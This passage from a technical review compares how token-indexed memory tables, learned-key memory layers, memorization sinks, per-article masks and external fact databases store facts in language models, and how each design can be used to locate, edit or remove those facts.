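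In the 20-layer model, writing at layer 11 gave perfect recall of single facts, while the same effort at layer 2 gave 25 per cent. Li concludes that the memory has to be late enough for its output to be close to the final answer. But EngramEdit succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time with changes made before the first layer. The models and the optimisation differ, so these results don't contradict each other, though the best layer for an edit evidently depends on the editor as well as the model.

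Li's edits also depended on wording. In a small test with four facts and five rewordings each, a fact written for one phrasing worked for half of the rewordings. Writing it for all five phrasings fixed this. Given "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", the model could recall either fact almost perfectly but could rarely answer where the doctor works. On 63 such pairs, it answered correctly 91 per cent of the time when the question ended in the words of the second fact, and 13 per cent when it didn't.

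When Li switched off the entire memory table in a trained model, the model kept 93 per cent of its factual recall. Most of what it had learned in training therefore didn't depend on the table, even though new facts could easily be written into it.

The editor also decides what kind of phrase a fact is tied to. EngramEdit writes at the end of the subject's name, so its vectors tend to be tied to names. Li writes at the end of the prompt, where the phrase may contain only the relation, as in "my favourite spice is". When Li added a second user's facts with the same sentence patterns to one shared table, recall of the first user's facts fell from 64 to 8 per cent. Similarly, when the GPT-2 experiment used invented subjects with no stored facts, the model gave another subject's answer in 69 per cent of cases, because a phrase like "founded in the year" leads to the same rows whatever the subject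 is. A fact about Spain could go into the rows for "of Spain" or "the capital is", and either version could pass a disabling test like the one in EngramEdit.

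## Words with several meanings and names made of several tokens

"Spain" is a convenient example because it is a single token that nearly always means the same country. Most things a model stores facts about have no such token. "Python" can mean a snake or a programming language, and "Diana, Princess of Wales" spans at least five tokens, none of which is used only for her. In both cases the lookup finds a labelled row, but the label doesn't show which thing the row's contents are about.

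### Several slots for one token

*MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) criticizes existing token-indexed tables for giving both meanings of "python" the same memory. It also argues that such tables waste parameters, because "cat" and "cats" get separate rows with much the same content, while "bank" gets only one row for both a financial institution and the edge of a river.

This objection is weaker against STEM than against designs that add a whole row to the hidden state. STEM's gate can strengthen different entries of the row for "python" in different contexts, so the two meanings can use different entries.

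MoME (mixture of memory embeddings) gives each token several vectors per layer, called slots, and lets the hidden state choose among them. At each position it works like this:

1. The current token selects a row, which contains M slots m_1 to m_M.
2. Each attention head computes a score for every slot number from the hidden state h: s = W h + b.
3. The head keeps the highest-scoring slots, usually two, and converts their scores into weights that add up to 1: α_a = σ(s_a) / Σ_b σ(s_b). Scores of 2 and −1, for example, give weights of about 0.77 and 0.23.
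4. The head adds the weighted slots to v, the vector that attention passes on from this position: v_new = v + γ Σ_a α_a m_a. A second gate, γ, lies between 0 and 2 and also depends on the hidden state.

The memory therefore acts inside attention, not in the feed-forward layers.

Li and colleagues trained MoME, STEM and a simpler design that adds one fixed row per token at the same place in attention as MoME's slots. Bits per byte measures prediction error, so lower is better. CORE averages scores on 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

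| Model without memory | Memory design | Memory parameters | Bits per byte | CORE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | STEM | 755 million | 0.8633 | 0.148 |
| | Fixed row in attention | 94 million | 0.8620 | 0.153 |
| | MoME | 94 million | 0.8623 | 0.159 |
| 350 million | STEM | 1,342 million | 0.7697 | 0.218 |
| | Fixed row in attention | 168 million | 0.7651 | 0.221 |
| | MoME | 168 million | 0.7647 | 0.220 |
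| 600 million | STEM | 1,409 million | 0.7564 | 0.256 |
| | Fixed row in attention | 470 million | 0.7427 | 0.253 |
| | MoME | 470 million | 0.7461 | 0.274 |

MoME uses far fewer parameters than STEM and beats it in every comparison, but the fixed row also beats STEM in five of the six. Much of the improvement over STEM therefore seems to come from moving the memory into attention. MoME's results against a fixed row of equal size are mixed.

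In a longer run on 100 billion tokens, MoME scored 0.369 on CORE, compared with 0.348 for the fixed row. Accuracy rose by nine points on CommonsenseQA and seven on BoolQ, but the gains on factual recall were only two points on Jeopardy quiz questions and less than one on questions drawn from Wikidata.

A separate control tested whether the choice of slot has to depend on context. The model reached 0.6990 bits per byte when the choice depended on the hidden state, 0.7018 when it was random but fixed, and 0.7044 when it was learned from the token alone. An ordinary model without memory reached 0.7042. These results support using context, but the token-only result is odd. Choosing by token alone always combines the same slots for a given token, which amounts to a fixed row, and fixed rows clearly helped in the other experiments. Each figure comes from a single training run, so I would treat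 the comparison as suggestive.

### Do the slots follow meaning?

Li and colleagues show three prompts for "python", two about software and one about a snake in a reptile house. At the attention head they display, both software prompts favour the same slot, while the snake prompt favours a different one. "Bank", "apple" and "cell" behave similarly. These are selected examples, and the head displayed differs from word to word.

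They also ran a broader test on Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, labelled by whether the word has the same meaning in both. They kept 670 pairs in which the word was a single token and had some context before it in both sentences. If slots follow meaning, the slots chosen for the word in the two sentences should differ more when its meanings differ. They did at 117 of the 144 combinations of layer and head, compared with about 72 expected by chance.

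The effect is small, though. The largest average difference was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, at a head whose second gate was nearly closed, so its memory hardly reached the rest of the model. After adjusting for the second gate, 15 combinations showed a clear effect, compared with about four expected by chance. Only 81 of the tokens occurred in both kinds of pair, so part of the difference may come from comparing different words rather than different meanings.

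### What is left of the label

The row still belongs to "python". In the 100-billion-token model, 12 layers have a memory, each row has 12 slots and each slot holds 128 numbers, so the token owns

12 × 12 × 128 = 18,432 numbers

The individual slots within a row are not labeled. The weights that score the slots are the same for every token, and no slot in the row for "python" is reserved for the snake meaning. To find out what slot 7 of "python" contains, researchers have to collect examples and look for a pattern, as they do for a unit in an ordinary model. However, they have only 144 slots to examine instead of every unit in the network.

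In STEM, the word "python" determines the exact vector, but in MoME one has to run the model to find out which slots it will use, and the answer can change with an earlier sentence. Each of the 12 heads in a layer also picks its own two slots from the same row of 12, so together the heads may read the entire row. One head may use a slot for snakes that another head uses for software.

Even a slot used only for snakes would contain whatever the row holds about pythons, such as their diet and habitat, so it would separate the word's meanings but not individual facts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't measure effects on predictions. A first causal test would be to disable the slots used most for sentences about snakes, then ask the model about both snakes and programming.

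In an optional version of MoME, similar tokens share a row, so the row's label no longer identifies a single token. This version predicted slightly better at equal size. It groups tokens whose embeddings are close, which might merge "cat" with "cats" but also "Spain" with "Portugal".

Tseng and De Sa (2026), in *L3*, had already given tokens several vectors each, but their design makes tracing easier because each vector has its own key, which also belongs to the token. The parameters that recognise a context for "python" are therefore as clearly labelled as the vectors they select. The number of vectors depends mostly on how often a token ends common phrases. "Then" gets 512 and the fragment "orm" gets one, so a rare surname with many facts attached might get very few. The layer also blends all of a token's vectors instead of picking two, so a fact could easily be spread over many of them.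 In a model with two such layers, the second blended the vectors more evenly than the first.

### Token rows as attention values

Kang (2026), in *Memory Attention*, keeps one fixed row per token and lets attention supply the context. In attention, queries and keys determine the weights, and the vectors being mixed are called values. Kang drops the matrix that normally computes the values and uses

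value = key + token's row

If a head at "is" puts a weight of 0.6 on "Spain", it receives 0.6 times its part of the row for "Spain", so the row can influence the answer at "is" within a single layer. Replacing the row wouldn't change that layer's attention weights, which depend only on queries and keys. This makes a row's direct contribution easier to calculate than in STEM, where the row first changes a hidden state that attention then uses.

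However, the context controls the row only coarsely. Like Engram's gate, a head can scale its part of the row up or down but cannot select single entries. Unless different heads specialise in different relations, later shared layers have to select the entries.

Memory Attention lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 31.55 to 28.64 and raised average accuracy on seven tasks from 40.7 to 41.4 per cent, but it also increased the number of parameters from 373 million to 1,135 million. Kang says the results don't separate the effect of the design from that of the extra parameters. The experiments didn't test where facts are stored.

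### Which row could hold a fact about Diana?

*Patchscopes* (2024) gives a well-known picture of how an ordinary model puts a name together. The researchers ran the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and copied the hidden state at the last token, "Wales", from each of the early layers. They pasted it into a second prompt that asked for a description of an unnamed subject. The model's descriptions changed with the layer:

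| Layer | What the model described |
| --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961–1997), first wife of Prince Charles |

This name is one example, but the researchers also compared the descriptions of 400 subjects with Wikipedia. The match improved over roughly the first five layers and was much better for famous subjects than obscure ones.

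The experiment shows when the model identifies who the name refers to, which may be before it retrieves any facts about that person. All the layers above the sixth still ran after the paste, and they could have supplied Diana's dates once they received enough information to identify her. The last line of the table therefore doesn't show that layer 6 had already retrieved the dates.

Suppose a model with one row per token stores the fact that Diana, Princess of Wales, was born in 1961, and that each word and comma in her name is one token. The row for "Diana" is an obvious candidate for storing it, but the model reads from left to right and has not yet processed "Princess of Wales" at that position. Unless earlier text mentions her, the gate cannot distinguish her from Diana Ross or the Roman goddess. The rows for "Princess" and "of" are used in even more contexts.

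That leaves "Wales", the first position where the full name is available. In a high enough STEM layer, the gate there could let through entries that matter only for Diana. The architecture therefore allows her birth year to be stored in the row for a country, though that would be a strange place to look for it. In the lowest layers, a gate that receives something like "a country in the United Kingdom" would have no basis for selecting those entries. The model also couldn't retrieve the fact from that row whenever the text uses "Princess Diana" or "Diana Spencer", since neither name contains "Wales". STEM's schemes for swapping names of unequal length don't help locate the fact, because they replace rows at every position without showing which one carries it.

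Longer lookups can still miss the token that identifies a person. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", Engram's longest n-gram ending at "Wales" is "Princess of Wales", which also fits Catherine, the current holder of the title. Cheng and colleagues show the gate opening on this phrase. Even the four-token lookup in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would reach back only to the comma and miss "Diana".

Engram seems to help assemble names. At the last token of a name, the hidden states in its layer 5 most resemble those around layer 12 of a comparison model without the memory. One would expect this if the rows helped identify the subject early, whether or not they also held facts about it.

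### One fact under several spellings

The opposite problem arises when one fact could be stored in several places. Many vocabularies give different token numbers to "Apple" with and without a leading space, and to "Apple" and "apple". A table like STEM's then has several rows for the same word, and a fact learned through one row isn't automatically in the others.

Engram merges such variants before the lookup. This was one of three features whose removal hurt its predictions most, so separate rows for each spelling probably waste capacity. But merging makes ambiguity worse, because capitalization can distinguish meanings, as with "Apple" the company and "apple" the fruit, or "Turkey" and "turkey". A table therefore either stores some content twice or puts more meanings in one row.

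No spelling rule will merge "Spain" with "España". Ordinary feed-forward units, such as the entity cell for Paris, have an advantage because they respond to hidden states, which can become similar for two names of the same thing. In a token-indexed model, either the row for "España" needs its own copy of a fact about Spain, or shared weights have to connect both names to that fact. In the second case, at least part of the fact is stored outside the rows.

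### From Madrid back to Spain

A model can also learn a fact in one direction but not the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time when prompted with the name. When the training statements put the name first, it was right 50 per cent of the time in the trained direction and 0 per cent in reverse. Training on thirty rewordings of each statement didn't help when they all kept the same order.

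They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the child only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and the model may have declined to discuss private individuals.

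Changing the training data can reduce this failure. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, did so by also training on text in reverse order, with names kept intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the training data and raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversed questions from near zero to 50 per cent.

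A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions might have learned one representation of it or two. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated this in models trained to fill in hidden words. On facts about invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4 per cent of reversed questions correctly and a version of Gemma 3 answered 45 per cent. Both scores fell to zero when training never required the models to predict the name that came first. The researchers then compared feed-forward activations for 20 facts and their reversals. The activations for the two directions remained far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish a fact and its reversal from other pairs of facts.

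They conclude that the directions behave like separate entries. I find the training result more convincing than the comparison of activations, because a model about to output "Madrid" and one about to output "Spain" should differ internally even if both use the same stored fact. The two analyses also disagree about which training method groups facts more strongly by subject. A more direct test would be to disable the parameters behind one direction and test the other.

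*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging the two names doesn't always give a valid reversal. For example, "Madrid is the capital of" has one right answer, while "Who was born in Madrid?" has millions.

The evidence suggests that a model learns at least two separate links for the capital of Spain, so finding that the row for "Spain" supplies "Madrid" would explain only one of them.

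### Counting the rows for Tom Cruise's mother

The prompt "The mother of Tom Cruise is" shows how these problems combine. If every word is one token, the 1B model with STEM tables in five layers reads 6 × 5 = 30 rows. Fifteen of them belong to "The", "of" and "is", which occur in almost any English text, and five belong to "mother". The remaining ten, which contain 81,920 numbers, belong to "Tom" and "Cruise".

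LongCat, the n-gram model that *EngramEdit* modifies, looks up six sequences for the name "Tom Cruise" in "The mother of Tom Cruise". At "Tom", it looks up "of Tom", "mother of Tom" and "The mother of Tom". At "Cruise", it looks up "Tom Cruise", "of Tom Cruise" and "mother of Tom Cruise". Each sequence length has four hashed tables, so the model looks up 24 rows in total.

Other prompts share these lookups to different degrees:

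| Prompt | Same fact? | STEM name rows shared, of 10 | LongCat n-grams shared, of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The father of Tom Cruise is" | no | 10 | 3 |
| "The mother of Tom Hanks is" | no | 5 | 3 |
| "The father of Tom Hanks is" | no | 5 | 1 |
| "The mother of the actor Tom Cruise is" | yes | 10 | 1 |
| "The son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer is" | yes, reversed | 0 | 0 |

In LongCat, the question about Tom Hanks's mother shares more n-grams with the original prompt than a rewording of the same fact does. The reversed question shares nothing with the original prompt in either design. Hash collisions would add more overlaps in LongCat.

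MoME, like STEM, has one row per token in each memory layer. Its 12 memory layers therefore hold 24 rows for "Tom" and "Cruise", which contain 288 slots in total. The model reads at least 48 of these slots and possibly all of them, depending on the context.

If a model knows ten facts about each of 100 people called Tom, it uses the five STEM rows for "Tom" for all 1,000 facts, and 990 of them have nothing to do with Cruise. Editing those rows to change the fact about his mother would put all the others at risk, much as specificity fell when EngramEdit was allowed to change single tokens. The rows for "Cruise" are a better target, but the model also uses them for his birthplace, his films and any company called Cruise. In this example, only the lookups for "mother of Tom Cruise" are specific to both the person and the relation, and the model doesn't use them when someone writes "Tom Cruise's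 mother" instead.

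## Memories addressed by learned keys, documents or database entries

Stored knowledge can be labeled by things other than tokens. In some designs the model learns its own addresses, while other designs reserve parameters for each document or move facts out of the network into a database that people can read. Researchers have tested several of these designs more thoroughly than they have tested STEM.

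### Slots that the model addresses itself

A learned-key memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer with a table of perhaps a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, like a unit in an ordinary layer, but the model reads only the few slots whose keys best match the hidden state. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, describe the lookup:

1. A projection turns the hidden state into a query q.
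2. The layer finds the k slots whose keys have the largest dot products with q.
3. It converts these scores into weights s_i that add up to 1, and mixes the values: y = Σ_i s_i v_i.
4. In the improved version, a gate computed from the hidden state rescales the entries of y.

Comparing q with a million keys at every position would be slow, so the layer uses a shortcut from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). It splits the query into halves q₁ and q₂ and keeps two lists of 1,024 half-keys each, a_i and b_j. Slot (i, j) has the score q₁ · a_i + q₂ · b_j, so 2,048 comparisons are enough to find the best of 1,024 × 1,024 slots. This matters for tracing because 1,024 slots share each half-key, and only the value is specific to one slot.

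The memory helps most with factual questions. An ordinary model with 373 million parameters scored 17.7 on TriviaQA. Adding about a million slots, shared by three layers, raised this to 28.1, while a mixture-of-experts model with even more parameters reached 19.9. On PIQA, the test about everyday physical tasks, the same three models scored 67.5, 71.2 and 68.9. The mixture-of-experts model may have been a weak baseline, though, because Berges and colleagues trained it with one routing rule and tested it with another. Engram's advantage over mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, wasn't concentrated in factual tasks.

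The slots are numbered but have no descriptive labels. Only running the model shows which slots it reads at "Spain", and the selection can change with the context.

### Writing a fact into a few hundred slots

Slots without names can still be useful for storing new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025), the researchers add a fact by changing only slots that the model reads for that fact and seldom reads otherwise. Their model has 1.3 billion parameters plus a million slots in its middle layer, and reads 128 slots per token. For each fact, they fill a batch with 64 paraphrases, count how often the model reads each slot, and compute

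score of slot i = ( c_i / Σ_j c_j ) × log( (B + 1) / (b_i + 1) )

Here c_i is the number of times the model reads slot i in the batch, B is the number of background batches of general web text (1,000), and b_i is the number of those background batches in which the model reads the slot at least once. Search engines use the same formula, called TF-IDF, to find the words that are typical of a document. Suppose the batch contains 10,000 reads. A slot read 400 times in the batch and also read in 900 background batches scores about 0.004. A slot read only 40 times, but in only three background batches, ranks higher, with a score of about 0.022. The method then updates the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

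Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 TriviaQA facts in sequence, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. They compared their method with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, and with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank correction to each weight matrix.

| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions score |
| --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 89 per cent |
| LoRA | 71 per cent |
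| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11 per cent |

The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the baselines. Part of the gap in forgetting comes from the optimiser, the rule for updating parameters during training, because each method used the one that suited it best. When LoRA used the sparse method's optimiser, its NaturalQuestions score fell only from 0.14 to 0.09, but its score on the new facts stopped at 0.58, while the sparse method exceeded 0.7. The sparse method still forgot less than the baselines when it used their optimiser.

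A more informative control varied which of the memory model's parameters were updated. Fine-tuning all of them caused severe forgetting, and updating every slot the batch reads caused more forgetting than updating only the selected slots. Having a memory layer therefore isn't enough, and the benefit comes from choosing the right slots to update.

The number of slots that must be updated to teach the model a fact varies. For the fact that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was named Vienna, the model read 169 slots in common across all the paraphrases and the question, and updating 25 slots was enough for a right answer. For the first American-born winner of golf's British Open, it read 193 slots in common and needed 100 updated. A typical fact had 100 to 500 slots in common across its paraphrases and question.

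This overlap between statements and questions is an advantage over the n-gram memory of Gao and colleagues, where a question never retrieved the rows written for a statement. A learned key responds to a hidden state, which can be similar for two different wordings. But the published examples include the name *Rising Damp* in every version, so they don't show whether the slots would also respond to a description of the sitcom without its name.

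Like other edits, the experiment shows where one can write a new fact, but not where the model stores an old one. The shared slots may include some that the model reads for almost any English sentence. Lin and colleagues didn't switch off the slots for Vienna afterwards, whereas the *EngramEdit* researchers did switch off their vectors. A small drop in the NaturalQuestions score also doesn't show whether the model can still answer other questions about *Rising Damp*.

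*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that have already been pretrained, and also reports minimal forgetting. That result is less surprising in this setting, because the model learned its old facts before the slots existed, so changing the slots doesn't alter the parameters that store those facts.

### Units reserved for repeated text

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, decide during training where memorised text should go. They divide the hidden units of each feed-forward layer into shared units, which are always active, and a pool of "sinks". Every training passage has an identifier, in the larger experiments a number computed from its tokens. The identifier determines which sinks are active, so the same passage activates the same sinks each time it recurs:

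y = W_d ( m(passage) ⊙ activations )

The mask m contains a 1 for each shared unit and each of the passage's sinks, and a 0 for all other sinks.

No rule forbids the shared units from memorising the passage. The method relies on forgetting instead. Each repetition strengthens the model's memory of the exact wording, and training on other passages weakens it. A sink escapes most of this interference because it is inactive for most other passages. In simplified form, after N training steps of which k show the passage,

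memory in shared units ≈ a k − b (N − k)

memory in sinks ≈ a k − b p (N − k)

where p is the share of other passages that activate a given sink. With the invented values k = 100, N = 10,000, a = 1, b = 0.01 and p = 0.3, the shared units end up with 1 and the sinks with about 70. Grammar and other general patterns survive in the shared units because other passages reinforce them.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 that they repeated 128 times. An ordinary model learned the repeated stories almost perfectly. Switching off all the sinks in the researchers' model raised its prediction loss on those stories to about 66 per cent of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them. Its loss on new stories was about the same as the ordinary model's. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the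 gap between repeated and new stories. The method therefore preserves general ability, though the model still retains a good deal of the memorised text.

They also tried a stricter scheme in which repeated passages updated only the reserved units and all other text updated only the rest. The resulting model predicted new text worse. Removing the reserved units still harmed it, even though only they were updated on the repeated text, because the other units had adapted to their presence. This resembles the image generator that failed without its n-gram memory. Sinks reduce the problem because each one is often inactive, so the rest of the network can't come to depend on it.

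Removing memorised text may not require reserved units. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed memorised passages through the training of the ordinary Pythia models. They could ablate the memorisation in the final model by intervening on a small set of influential parameters. It is harder to do this without damaging the model's other abilities. When Ghosal and colleagues searched ordinary models for the units responsible for memorisation, they could remove random strings of tokens fairly cleanly, but removing natural stories did more damage to general ability.

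### One mask per Wikipedia article

The 2025 experiments always switched off the whole pool, so they couldn't show whether one document's sinks held its contents. The successor, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), tests this directly. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and gave each of about six million articles its own mask. Each layer has 500 shared units and 8,000 sinks, and each article activates 100 of those sinks.

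Each article has its own combination of 100 sinks but shares the individual sinks with other articles. Each sink is active for one article in 80, or about 75,000 articles, and two articles share 1.25 sinks on average. One can remove an article by never using its mask again. Permanently setting its sinks to zero would be less precise, since about 72 per cent of all other articles would lose at least one sink.

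To measure recall, Ghosal and colleagues divided the probability of the right answer by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones, after adjusting for length. They counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1. They replaced an article's mask with that of the most similar other article and compared 200 facts that occur in several articles with 200 that occur in only one. The ratios for shared facts hardly changed, while most of those for single-article facts fell towards zero. Some single-article facts survived, but a model retrained without the article could also predict these, presumably by inference from related text. Two standard methods for removing knowledge from a trained model damaged shared facts about as fast as they removed the article's own.

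This result is stronger than the Spain swap because it combines removal, specificity and two kinds of baseline. In principle, the mask might still just tell the shared weights which article the text comes from, and those weights might supply the facts. A second experiment, on the Harry Potter books, counts against this. If the shared weights still held the books' contents and lacked only the signal to retrieve them, a little more training should have brought the contents back. Such training reversed the effect of a standard forgetting method in fewer than ten steps, but the model with sinks resisted it.

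The label doesn't help locate the fact that Madrid is Spain's capital, however. Many Wikipedia articles state or imply it, so it should end up in the shared units, which have no label. The masks isolate what is specific to a source, which suits a publisher who wants an article removed, but they can't be used to find where the model stores common knowledge.

A mask is also less convenient than a token, because a prompt contains words such as "Spain" but not the title of the article that answers the question. The researchers supplied the right article in the tests, but in everyday use another component would have to choose it.

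### Facts in a database

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) labels individual facts. Before training, a language model goes through Wikipedia and inserts a lookup before each fact it recognises. For example, a sentence about Napoleon's birth contains the query "Napoleon, Birth Date", the returned value "August 15, 1769", and then the original date. The entries form a database of 54.6 million facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value.

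Training works as usual, except that the returned values don't count towards the prediction error:

L = − Σ_t m_t log p( x_t | all earlier tokens )

Here m_t is 0 for tokens inside a returned value and 1 for nearly all other tokens. The model learns to write the query and to copy the value afterwards, but not to produce the value. When it later answers a question about Spain, it can write "Spain, capital" as a query. A separate program finds the entry closest in meaning to the query and inserts "Madrid", or "unknown" if no entry is close enough.

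In this design, the subject, relation and answer are directly readable. An entry containing "Madrid" clearly records a fact about Spain and doesn't just identify the country. Changing "Madrid" to "Berlin" would not affect the entry for Spain's currency, whereas swapping STEM rows might also change the model's answer about the currency.

Readable lookups also expose mistakes. In one generated biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the model queried the database for the year he joined his club. The database returned "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model wrote "2013". The year didn't come from that entry, so the model either guessed it or recalled it from its parameters. The record shows what the model retrieved, but a reader still has to check whether the model used it.

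One fact can also correspond to several entries. The database has 8.5 million different relation names, about one for every six entries, so "capital" and "capital city" could easily be separate relations. If someone deleted only "Spain, capital", the program might return the next most similar entry instead. The fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain would also need its own entry for questions that start from Madrid.

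Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, by removing the database entries for 5 per cent of the data. A statistical test could no longer distinguish the model's answers about those authors from the answers of a model that had never learned about them. Performance on the remaining authors and general knowledge stayed the same. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had first put the whole data set into the database. Facts that the annotating model misses stay in the ordinary training text, where the network can memorise them.

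In the conference version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues also varied how many facts they moved out of the model, starting with those that were hardest for an ordinary model to learn. Moving more facts improved both text prediction and factual accuracy, without clearly lowering scores on general language tests.

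### What the model still knows without its database

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written query with a hidden state. Each entry's key is a vector, but its value is still readable text with a link to the source document. The researchers trained a 360-million-parameter model on 90 billion tokens of web text and compared it with an ordinary model trained on the same text. The last column gives results with the model's lookups disabled.

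| Test | Ordinary model | With database | Without lookups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

On TriviaQA, the model without lookups scores half as high as the ordinary model, which suggests that training kept many facts out of its parameters. As with Engram, some of the loss may come from running a model in a way it wasn't trained to run. But here the database entries visibly contain answers, so it is clearer what the model has lost.

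Without lookups, the model clearly still has some factual knowledge. It keeps about 60 per cent of its score on T-REx, where models complete short factual statements, though some of these statements are easy to guess, such as one in which the profession "actor" has to follow "an Indian". On FactScore, which checks the claims in generated biographies, it scores higher than the ordinary model even without lookups.

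Feldman and colleagues also come close to a sufficiency test. Without retraining the model, they enlarged its database from 240 million Wikipedia entries to 2.2 billion entries that also covered the web text. The model's predictions on unseen web text improved substantially, so the new entries supplied useful information that it couldn't get from its parameters or the smaller database.

The vector keys make retrieval more accurate but deletion harder. Every marked statement in the source text becomes a separate entry, so a common fact may have thousands. One can search for all entries with the value "Madrid", but then has to check the source documents to see which entries concern the capital of Spain. The model's queries are also no longer readable.

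### What each label gives up

The designs can be compared by what their labels name and by which of the five tests the researchers carried out, at least in part:

| Design | What the label names | Known before the model runs? | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STEM | A token | Yes | Sufficiency, within one model |
| Learned-key slots | A learned pattern without a name | No | Specificity, coverage, baseline |
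| Memorization sinks | A repeated passage | Yes | Necessity for the whole pool, specificity, baseline |
| Masks for Wikipedia articles | A source | Yes, if someone supplies the article | Necessity, specificity, baseline |
| Database with written queries | A subject and a relation | Entries yes, the model's choice no | Necessity, specificity, baseline |
| Database with vector keys | A piece of text and its source | Entries yes, the model's choice no | Necessity, sufficiency, specificity, baseline |

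The specificity tests differ in strength. Those for learned-key slots and memorization sinks measure general performance, while those for article masks compare individual facts. None systematically checks whether removing one fact about a subject leaves the model's other facts about that subject intact. The database with written queries is the most likely to pass such a test because each relation has its own entry.

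Its advantage requires somebody to decide in advance what counts as a fact, another model to mark the facts in billions of words, and the finished model to stop for lookups. Token labels need no such preparation because every text already consists of tokens, which makes them practical for a large model, even if they fit facts poorly.

STEM could still use the training method behind the sinks. If training sometimes replaced a token's row with an average one, the network would learn to work without the token's own row, and removing that row later would be a fairer test of what it contains.
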